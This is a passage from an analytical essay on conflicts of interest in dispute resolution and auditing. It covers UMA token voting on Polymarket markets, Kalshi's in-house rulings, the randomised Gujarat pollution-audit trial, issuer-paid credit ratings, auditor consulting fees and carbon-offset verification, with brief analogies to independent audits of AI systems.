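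Voters can also make up their minds first and bet afterwards. In the 2025 market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit, more than 57% of the $242 million in trading came in the last six days, after the market should have settled, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. By then the outfit was public knowledge, and people were betting on how the vote would go. A large voter has an advantage in such betting, even if the vote is sincere.

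A better test would compare voters with and without bets in the same disputes. Suppose 60% of voters with no bet choose "yes", compared with 95% of those who hold "yes" shares and 15% of those who hold "no" shares. These gaps could reflect belief as well as bias, because people who read the rules as favouring "yes" will tend to buy "yes". To separate the two, an investigator could count only bets placed before the disputed point came up, including those the voter later sold. Someone who bets in January that a company will sell a factory by June is predicting what the company will do, so the bet doesn't show how that person would read a rule about late announcements. If early buyers of "yes" still voted "yes" far more often than people with no bet, the stake would be the most likely reason.

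UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, gave Barron's a different defence, writing that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all" and were "meaningless to the ...". A recount could test this claim by removing the interested votes from each market. The result would depend on the 65% threshold as well as on who had the majority. If "no" won with 70% of all deposited tokens and people with "no" bets supplied 12 points of that, it would have had only 58% without them, and the question would have gone to another round of voting.

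Interested voters may also influence other voters, which a recount would not show. In March 2026, a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced on Discord that they would vote "yes" on whether Donald Trump had talked to Xi Jinping that month. The price of "yes" rose to 96.5 cents, although Devor found no fresh news about a conversation. Other voters could see that price and had a reason to side with the likely winner.

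Bloomberg's nine wallets raise the same difficulty. They may almost always win because they judge carefully, or because the group is so large that its choice usually becomes the verdict. Since more than half of all disputes end in "too early", careful and careless voters would agree much of the time anyway. A better test would be to compare the nine wallets' record in hard cases with the votes of people who didn't know how the nine would vote.

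### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025, traders exchanged about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two countries had not reached an agreement that met the rules, but someone proposed "yes" and others challenged it. This should have been one of the easy cases, since the public evidence pointed to "too early", but UMA's voters settled on "yes".

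CryptoNewz (2025) calls this a governance attack. Someone using the wallet name BornTooLate.Eth had become one of the largest holders of UMA tokens and used them to push for "yes". Other holders had stakes of similar size, so this one could not have reached 65% alone, and other voters must have chosen "yes" too. Some of them may have had bets or misread the rules, but others may have followed the side they expected to win. In an earlier dispute, the crypto news site DL News saw a conversation in which a token holder admitted voting against the answer they thought was right. Several people told the site that UMA's penalties encourage this.

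UMA then penalized the wrong voters, those who had opposed the false answer. The market's biggest winner made about $55,000 and its biggest loser lost about $73,000. These sums are small enough that a fall in the token's price could, in theory, have deterred the attack. Suppose the biggest winner had been a voter with $2 million in tokens. A 3% fall would have cost that voter $60,000, more than the bet earned. Either the people behind the "yes" vote didn't expect one bad verdict to lower the price that much, or they didn't own enough tokens to care.

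Polymarket refused to give refunds, saying this was not a "market failure", and promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat. It had refunded traders in 2024, after UMA's voters decided that Trump's son Barron had not been involved in launching a cryptocurrency. Lambur told DL News that "no" was "the least bad answer in a difficult situation", but Polymarket said UMA "got this resolution wrong". The company can therefore compensate traders for a bad verdict, but it decides when to do so.

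### The Strategy bitcoin sale

The most disputed verdict of 2026 had more to do with the question than with the voters. Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company known for its huge bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Under the rules, the answer was "yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on that date, and information from the company was one of the main sources of evidence.

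On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The market was still open, and within hours the price of "yes" reached 81 cents. Then Polymarket added a note to the market's page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of "yes" collapsed. Two proposals to resolve the market as "no" were challenged, which sent the question to UMA's voters. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power backed "no" on 3 June.

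Estimates of the trading in this market range from $60 million, in The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), to $175 million, in Cross's account. A trader known as willo2 claimed to have bought heavily after the filing came out and lost $500,000. Two similar markets, with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, had already settled on "yes" without a dispute. The dispute in this market was over whether a sale that became public in June should count, since nobody seriously disputed that it had happened in May.

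Polymarket's reading has a practical argument in its favor. If late evidence counts, nobody can safely pay out on "no" at the deadline, because an undisclosed sale might come to light a week later. But Polymarket could have written that rule before people placed their bets. Under the rule it added, the answer was already "no" when 1 June began, yet the company left the market open that day. The company also promises in its documentation that clarifications will not change the basic intent of a question, and requiring an announcement may change the intent of a question about a sale.

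The threat of losing money gave voters a reason to accept the note whatever they thought of it. Before the vote finished, willo2 predicted that voters would have to ratify the result because Polymarket had written it into the rules. A voter who considered the note unfair could still see that "no" was likely to win and that opposing it would cost money. The 98.6% is therefore good evidence that voters followed the note, but poor evidence that the note was right. One trader alleged that the voters held "no" bets. Some may have, but the threat of losing money also gave voters without bets a reason to choose "no".

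Polymarket also changed the direction of the vote in a $12 million market on whether Trump and Xi had spoken. Two weeks into the war with Iran, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he answered, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report the two leaders' calls, never confirmed a conversation in March. At the end of the month, with the odds strongly favouring "yes", Polymarket said there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that they had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled on "no". Devor identified two voters who held "no" bets and voted "no", but after the announcement their votes looked the same as those of people applying the platform's reading of the rules.

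A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) expresses doubt that token voters will generally settle on the correct or fair answer. People often disagree about what is fair, and many disputes are about that disagreement. The voters in both of these markets did converge, but they converged on a statement by the rule-writer. Deposits can make voters follow a clear signal, whether it comes from the evidence, a large token holder or the platform.

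Polymarket is thus involved in UMA's verdicts, even though it cannot overrule a vote. The trader willo2 suspected that insiders had profited from the Strategy note, but offered little evidence apart from its timing. The company had a more obvious interest in a market from late 2025. Traders had bet over $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform before the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In November it opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that made it "live". Polymarket controlled both the launch and the wording of the question, though a UMA vote decided the outcome.

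### How much voters stand to lose

Liu and colleagues found 24 markets too large for UMA's deposits to secure. These were less than 1% of the markets they checked, but someone planning a fraud can choose to attack one of them. As betting grows, the deposits will not keep pace unless the token's price rises or more people deposit.

But by May 2026 the price of a UMA token had fallen to 51 cents, down 98% from its peak in February 2021. All the tokens together were worth about $46 million, compared with about $3 billion at the peak price. Even if holders had deposited every token that May, and cheats were certain to lose all of theirs, the system could have secured a market only against gains of up to about $30 million, or 65% of the tokens' total value.

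Actual penalties are far smaller. One trader in the Strategy market held 49,695 "yes" shares, which would have paid about $49,700 if "yes" had won. Suppose a UMA voter had the same bet and $100,000 in deposited tokens. At the rate UMA charged at launch, the voter would lose $100 for voting for the losing side. If voting "yes" raised the chance of a "yes" verdict by more than 0.2 percentage points, the voter could expect to profit from voting "yes" regardless of the evidence.

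A vote that small will seldom make even that much difference, so the penalty may be enough to keep small holders honest. A holder with $3 million in tokens, more than 6% of the supply in May, would face a penalty of $3,000, and the vote would have to raise the chance by about 6 points to be worthwhile. A holder that large might well manage this, especially by announcing the vote in advance, so the penalty is weakest against the voters with the most power over the verdict.

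Some voters may risk no deposit of their own. The startup UMA.rocks lets token holders delegate their votes to a committee, and Cross found that it advertised them a yearly return of 21.12%. ReadOn estimates that UMA.rocks cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes. If the committee votes for a losing answer, UMA takes the penalty from the delegated deposits. Unless the committee's members have deposited their own tokens or must repay the losses, they can profit from a bet while the token holders pay the penalty for a bad vote.

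It is realistic to worry that voters will bet on the disputes they decide. A former UMA.rocks member known as Scout admitted to doing so regularly. UMA.rocks removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation, which Scout denied. Scout defended the practice of betting while voting, arguing that people without a bet don't do the research.

### Reforms and a lawsuit

UMA's main reform so far restricts who can propose answers. In August 2025 it passed a change that lets only approved users do so for Polymarket's questions, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), although Polymarket's guide *Resolution* describes proposing as open to anyone. The restriction makes sense because many disputes begin with a premature proposal. Experienced proposers should make fewer such mistakes, and those who keep making them can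 lose the right to propose.

The number of disputes and the number of markets have both kept rising since then, so proposals may still have become more accurate. The change did not affect the voters' stakes. Anyone can still buy UMA tokens, bet on a market, force a vote by challenging the proposed answers and then vote in it.

OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes newer UMA software for Polymarket's updated contracts, with adjustable bonds and challenge periods, and lists of who may propose answers. Larger bonds could discourage careless proposals and frivolous challenges, but they would not stop a voter from holding a bet on the outcome.

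UMA could try to exclude voters with bets by checking the same blockchain records the journalists used. This would catch careless voters, but others could move their bets to a new wallet. To enforce the ban properly, UMA would have to know who its voters are, and so end the anonymity it now allows them.

A more thorough reform has stalled. In 2025 Polymarket and Risk Labs, the team behind UMA, confirmed that they planned to improve or replace the process. Eigen Labs, which was helping them, told Bloomberg that the project was "on pause" and that the company had not worked on it for several months. In March 2026 Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called the current process "messy" and promised improvements without giving details. Polymarket's new American platform does not use UMA, but most trading still takes place on the international one, which does.

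William Wood and Thomas Bush, two traders who held "yes" shares in the Strategy market, sued Polymarket, Coplan and others in New York on 3 July. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and argue that Polymarket changed the terms after the fact, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They want the $1 per share that a "yes" would have paid. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports that they have also asked for triple damages and an injunction.

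*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) presents the suit as a challenge to the company's claim to have a reliable way of finding the truth. But the traders are suing the platform, not the anonymous voters. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over results, so a ruling for the traders could make a bad clarification more expensive than any penalty UMA imposes, but it would do little to deter a voter whom nobody can identify.

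### Kalshi's in-house decisions

Polymarket had a legal reason to let outsiders decide disputes. In 2022 it settled a case with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and moved its disputes to UMA. Chepkova explains that outsourcing them supported Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform outside the regulator's reach. The investor Nic Carter told the Journal that resolving disputes "should be Polymarket's responsibility".

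Its rival Kalshi does take that responsibility and has the final say on all its markets. It is registered with the CFTC and handles disputes under rules it files there. The company told Barron's that it avoids disputes by wording its contracts to cover every possible scenario. Liu and colleagues say this kind of design corrects mistakes and prevents manipulation, but makes more work for the operator. They also assume that everyone can trust the operator.

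Like an AI developer that grades itself, Kalshi applies rules that it wrote. But an exchange that earns fees from both sides of a bet usually has less to gain from a particular answer than a developer has from passing its own system. It can still have reasons to favor one side, such as keeping a large customer or not wanting to admit that it wrote a bad rule. If it does, the losing traders know whom to blame, and a regulator can demand an explanation. UMA's voters have a more direct stake in the result and less to fear from being identified.

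None of this shows that Kalshi gets more answers right. It has also had controversial results, including the football market that it settled in error. The two exchanges often take bets on the same events, so a researcher could collect pairs of markets that had nearly identical rules but settled differently. Independent judges who didn't know which exchange had given which answer could then decide which was correct. The researcher would have to exclude cases like the Strategy sale, unless both exchanges had said in advance whether a late announcement would count.

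## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Traders on Kalshi can't choose the staff who settle their bets, but a company audited by an outside firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. Supporters of independent AI audits expect this arrangement to produce lenient verdicts. A large field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested the same expectation by changing who chose and paid the auditors who measured factories' pollution.

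### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler fumes. Under the original system, the plant picked the auditor and negotiated the fee.

Under that system, an auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that the regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors can't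 have been taking them all. In the terms of the earlier model, an auditor's loss from exposure (L) was large, but the chance of exposure (p) was close to zero.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

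Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant a random auditor, which the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at an average plant and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the readings. Auditors knew there would be back-checks, but not where. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

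The researchers also used the back-checks to measure true pollution. The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same outlets, typically about ten days after the auditor. They were not certified to audit plants of this size, so they had no business from these plants to lose. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know anyone would check.

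Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor's reading and a back-check proves little. But differences caused by daily variation would not all favour the plant. For airborne particles, auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while back-checks found that 41% were. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of back-checks fell in that range.

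If plants had produced this cluster by deliberately aiming just below the limit, the back-checks would have shown it too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who lied only about dirty plants would have recorded those low readings, whereas auditors who skipped the measurement and wrote down a safe number would have missed both the very clean plants and the very dirty ones.

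Across all the pollutants, about 56 of every 100 back-checked readings in the old system were within the limit, but auditors passed about 85, so about 29 were false passes. The new system cut false passes by 23 points, or about 80%. Some auditors evidently still misreported readings, since auditors reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants in both groups knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. An honest auditor would then have recorded a lower reading than a surprise visitor. This may explain part of the gap between the two readings in the old system, but it can't explain why the gap was much smaller in the new one, where plants had more reason to clean up for the visit.

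The new system also changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system accounted for part of this difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly differed between the groups.

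The reductions came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if a report was accurate. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70%. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore get an accurate bad report and keep polluting as much as before.

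### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks as a package. No group of plants got only one of them, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The results are therefore strong evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for a partial reform, such as paying auditors from a common fund while companies still choose them.

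The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses, auditors can compete for work by being lenient. If auditors face back-checks but need the plant's business, they still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing more work.

The accuracy bonus is easier to assess because it started a year after the other changes. When it began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after allowing for the trend in each group. Plants were reducing their emissions over the two years, so more truthful reporting probably explains the jump. But the researchers did not withhold the bonus from a random group of auditors. They also showed auditors how their first-year readings would have scored, which may have helped. A seasonal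 rise in true pollution could also have contributed, and the old system's readings were too unreliable to rule that out.

Back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own, though Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative. When the colleges began visiting plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at one of them became more accurate at such plants.

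The higher fee made an honest audit affordable, but it probably didn't work as a reward for honesty. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more than they earned under the old system, while visiting the plants and analysing the samples added about 26,000 rupees to the costs of a firm that had been skipping this work. At a typical plant, an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would therefore have made slightly less profit.

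A new trial could separate the effects by dividing plants into four groups. One would keep the old system, one would get only random assignment and central payment, one would get only back-checks, and one would get all the changes. Duflo and colleagues judged their Gujarat sample too small for such a design, which would have left about 118 plants in each group.

### What happened after the trial

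Gujarat adopted the reform. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a new scheme in January 2015, with random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecking by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, describes the software that now assigns auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) summarises an official notice showing that the state was still assigning auditors at random in 2020.

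The rest of the system has worked less well. In 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reviewed 26 of the scheme's reports on large plants such as refineries and power stations. Only six of the 26 reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong, according to *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's study of air pollution in Gujarat. Auditors' readings did not match those of the regulator's inspectors or the plants' automatic monitors. The regulator had not pressed auditors about missing data, and the reports were not public.

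CAG doesn't say whether the mismatches favoured the plants, so they may reflect poor work rather than leniency. The state government also replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not total emissions. Still, the regulator had far less capacity to check than the reform relied on. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of operating permits it had granted under three of the main pollution laws more than tripled, but it collected only 25% more samples. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts.

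The blog gulzar05 (2017) had predicted this kind of trouble, arguing that auditing the auditors would not work on a large scale because it demands too much of weak public systems. Gujarat's experience doesn't settle whether it can work at that scale, because CAG did not repeat the trial's comparison of audits with back-checks. Repeating it and publishing the results would show whether false passes have stayed rare.

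Other Indian regulators have copied parts of the design. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to pick auditors at random for plants in its "orange" category and to pay them from fees it charges the plants. In return, plants that submit an audit are exempt from routine inspection. The exemption saves inspectors' time but removes a second measurement that could expose a bad audit.

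National rules followed in August 2025. They require random assignment and bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). But they also list audits assigned by the company among an auditor's tasks, and they leave fees to later guidelines. According to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), the rules do not mention conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid. Nearly half the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, so it is unclear who would do the back-checks.

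### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings also allow a comparison between payers. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid the agencies for ratings, but the agencies later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the switch in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). In the years between, issuers paid for Moody's rating of a bond and investors paid for S&P's.

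*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974, when S&P began charging issuers instead of investors. This comparison helps rule out an improving economy as the cause, since that should have raised both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, then rose after the switch until the two no longer differed. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality.

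This was not a randomised experiment, and S&P may have changed in other ways in 1974. Another change would have to explain why ratings rose on the bonds where S&P had most to gain. That is possible, because those bonds were riskier, and an agency can learn most from talking to the issuer when a bond is risky.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) develops this objection, arguing that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to private information. It found that when an agency paid by issuers was more optimistic than one paid by investors, the company tended to earn higher profits later. Agencies that switched to issuer payment also began to predict defaults relatively more accurately and in a more timely way. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too low and the higher ones were better informed.

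Both studies could be right. Suppose an agency paid by investors underrates 20 bonds in every 100 because it lacks private information. After it starts charging issuers instead, it corrects all 20 but overrates 10 others to please good customers. Its ratings now contain half as many errors, but every remaining error favours an issuer. An investor who cares only about average accuracy would prefer the new system, but a regulator that relies on ratings to catch the worst bonds might not.

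Two other studies, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, support the idea that a rater's financial stake affects its ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and one by investors, and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at risk. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

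### Consulting fees and company accounts

The evidence on company accounts is more mixed. By the late 1990s, the big accounting firms earned much of their money by selling other services to the companies they audited. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), puts these services at up to 70% of revenue in some firms. A firm that wrote a critical audit could therefore lose the client's other business as well as the audit fee.

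When American companies had to start disclosing the fees they paid their auditors, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined about 3,000 of these companies. Those that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to meet or narrowly beat profit forecasts. They also made larger discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that depend on managers' estimates and can shift profit between years. Both patterns may be signs that auditors let managers adjust the accounts to suit themselves.

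DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) checked whether the auditors of more than 1,100 companies in financial distress had warned that the company might not survive. Such a warning angers the client, so an auditor swayed by fees should be reluctant to issue one. They found no sign that auditors who earned more from selling the client other services gave fewer warnings.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study could measure. Nobody knows what a company's accruals would have been under an impartial auditor, so researchers estimate the normal level. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the link with accruals largely disappeared when they allowed for differences in companies' financial performance. Corrections to published accounts are better evidence that an audit failed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found fewer corrections at companies that bought tax advice from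 their auditors, perhaps because the auditors learned more about the business by giving it. But companies that bought services they did not clearly describe had more corrections.

DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors stay honest because they could lose their reputation and face lawsuits. This deterrent can be strong for a firm but weaker for the partners who handle one client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than the audit. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. Andersen had good reason not to risk its name for one client, and it collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came to light. But the Houston partners who handled Enron depended on the account far more than the firm did. A large firm's reputation protects the public only if the firm controls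 the people whose careers depend on one account.

These studies also can't show what would happen if companies stopped choosing and paying their auditors, because every company in them hired its own. They only compare companies that paid their auditors larger or smaller consulting fees. The American reforms after Enron still let companies hire their own auditors. They restricted the other services auditors could sell and created a body to oversee them, but Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

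Researchers drew opposite conclusions from the mixed results. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, describe a critic, Nelson, as preferring to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. They reply that doing nothing is the greater risk and that the auditing industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. Their worry about delay is reasonable, but the fee studies alone would not justify a costly reform, and much of their case depends on psychology.

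### Bias that auditors don't notice

Auditors in Gujarat who wrote down readings they had not taken presumably knew what they were doing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) presents a theory of "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest can also compromise professionals without their noticing. An auditor might accept one generous estimate because it is defensible, and then use it as the standard for the next.

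If so, penalties may do little. The testimony to the SEC makes this point, arguing that the agency responded to the scandals of the time as if the problem were intentional corruption and could be solved by appeals to conscience or threats of punishment.

Experimenters can tell sincere bias from lying by asking for a private opinion and paying for accuracy. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described such an experiment in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). Participants read the same information about a fictional company for sale, some as auditors for the seller and others as auditors for the buyer. They then privately estimated the company's true value, and the researchers rewarded them for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors gave estimates 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did, even though exaggeration could only cost them money.

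Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements were consistent with their private ones, which suggests that they believed what they said in public.

Participants in such experiments play a role for an hour or so and have no professional standards to uphold. But the same 2002 article also describes a test of 139 working auditors from a large accounting firm, who judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts, even though they had never met the client and received nothing from it. In real audits, auditors often work with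 the same client for years, which could make the bias stronger, although the risk of a lawsuit might make them more careful than participants in a study.

These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where paying for accuracy apparently did improve it, but the tasks were very different. A laboratory instrument measures the particles in boiler fumes, which leaves an auditor who uses it little room for wishful thinking. The value of a company depends on assumptions about its future, which an auditor can bias without noticing. Paying for accuracy gives auditors a reason to take a measurement, but it doesn't help them see which of their assumptions are biased. For judgements like valuations, removing the auditor's tie to the client is more promising than adding a penalty.

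An easier remedy is to leave the conflict in place and disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. One participant guessed a jar's value after a brief look from a distance, and earned more the closer the guess was. An adviser who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

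Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when their stake was secret and about $24 when the person they advised knew of it. Disclosure led people to take about $6 off the advice instead of $3, but the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses ended up higher and they earned less. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and that some exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice.

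Cain went on to study the shortcomings of disclosure in a doctoral dissertation, including which settings make them better or worse. In a later experiment with a different design, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. So disclosure may not always backfire, but neither result suggests that it reliably corrects a biased verdict. Readers who learn that a company paid for its own audit still don't know how much to discount the verdict.

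### Auditors of carbon offsets

Carbon offsets are a current example of a market where clients choose their auditors. A project that prevents greenhouse gas emissions, such as one that protects a forest, can sell a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it saves. The programmes that issue the credits require an outside auditor to check the claimed savings, and the project's developer usually hires that auditor.

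Many of the approved claims have been badly wrong. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst and colleagues combined studies of more than 2,000 projects and estimated that less than 16% of their credits represented real reductions. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Giles and Coglianese argue that more auditing won't restore confidence in the market. They note that auditors depend on the developers who select and pay them, and cite evidence from other fields that such dependence biases audits.

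The failure of audited credits doesn't show how much of the error came from developers choosing and paying their auditors, because there is no comparison group of projects with independently chosen auditors. Much of it probably came from the programmes' rules. Suppose a developer predicts that without its project, loggers would clear 1,000 hectares of forest. They clear 100, and the project earns credits for saving 900. Researchers later estimate from similar unprotected forests that loggers would have cleared only 250 hectares, so the project saved 150, or one-sixth of its claim. An auditor could have measured the 100 hectares perfectly and still approved the 900, because the programme's rules accepted the developer's prediction.

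In this example the rule-writer did more damage than the auditor. A programme that charges a fee for each credit it issues also gains from generous rules. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but the auditors would still have to apply the same rules.

### When changing selection and pay works

Of these cases, only the Gujarat trial stopped the audited party from choosing or paying the auditor and then measured the result. It succeeded under conditions that may not hold in other fields.

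Plants could neither refuse their auditor nor replace it, and the fee covered the cost of doing the work properly. The size of the fee is easy to overlook when the main concern is independence. AI evaluators with too small a budget also miss what a model can do, even if they have no stake in the verdict. If a common fund paid auditors too little, their audits could be careless even if they were no longer biased.

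The regulator could also act on bad reports, and sometimes did. Plants did not clean up where penalties were unlikely, even if the audit was accurate. Likewise, an accurate finding that an AI model is dangerous would do little if the developer could release the model anyway with few consequences.

The back-checkers had no stake of their own, at least during the two-year trial, but Duflo and colleagues warn that over time they might begin to collude with the auditors. A permanent scheme would therefore need to choose and pay its back-checkers as carefully as its auditors, and occasionally test them too. The researchers estimate the reform's extra costs, including cleanup, at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, though they call both figures tentative.

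Most importantly, a college technician could sample the same outlet within days and compare the result with the auditor's. This made false passes detectable, gave auditors reason to expect they would be caught, and let the regulator pay for accuracy. Credit ratings can also be checked, but more slowly, because it takes time to see whether a bond defaults. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a carbon project, so a second check can only replace one estimate with another.

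AI evaluations include both kinds of question. A developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, so a second team can rerun a hacking test on the same system with the same tools. This rerun is a better back-check than Gujarat's, because a factory's pollution may have changed between visits. But if two teams disagree about whether a model's safeguards reduce a risk enough, a rerun may not show which team is right.

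## Can a resolver without a stake know enough?

A technician with a sampling kit could check a factory in Gujarat without knowing much about its business. Many disputes require more knowledge, and the people who have it often have a stake too. Scout, whom UMA.rocks removed from its voting committee over manipulation allegations he denied, used this argument to defend betting on disputes he was deciding. Chepkova recounts that he saw a choice between traders with a conflict of interest and fools without one. ReadOn reports that he also claimed voters with no bet spend at most five minutes on research, while a bet gives people a reason to find the correct answer.

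Scout argues, as Vermeule does in defending interested officials, that people with a stake tend to know more and work harder. A trader who has followed Iranian diplomacy for months probably knows more about a disputed peace deal than the average token holder, and a trader with $10,000 at risk has more reason to read the documents. But expertise and effort don't always go together. A retired diplomat with no bet may have the expertise but see no reason to spend an evening on the question, and a gambler may work all night and still misread the treaty.

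### Paying for effort

A bet rewards research mainly before the trader buys. A trader who discovers early that a deal will fail can buy "no" shares cheaply. Once the vote begins, that trader profits from a "no" verdict whether or not it is correct. Further research pays only if it produces arguments for "no" or leads the trader to sell in time.

Five minutes is also enough for many disputes, since more than half of UMA's votes end in "too early". For harder ones, UMA could pay for research without giving the voter a stake in either answer. Suppose a voter is right 60% of the time after a quick look and 95% of the time after an hour's research, and values the hour at $20. Suppose also that UMA pays for each vote that an independent panel later upholds. The research raises the voter's chance of being paid by 35 percentage points, so it is worth doing if the payment is more than about $57.

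That payment would not keep a voter honest if they also held 10,000 "yes" shares. Raising the chance of a "yes" verdict by 2 percentage points would be worth $200 to them. The scheme also needs a panel that can establish the right answer, as the back-checkers in Gujarat could.

Traders can share what they know without voting. They already post evidence on Discord during UMA's disputes, where voters without bets can read it. Those voters still need enough background to notice when a trader has quoted a document selectively. Paying voters can't give them that background quickly, and people often acquire it by working closely with the party they will later judge.

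### How long an auditor should stay

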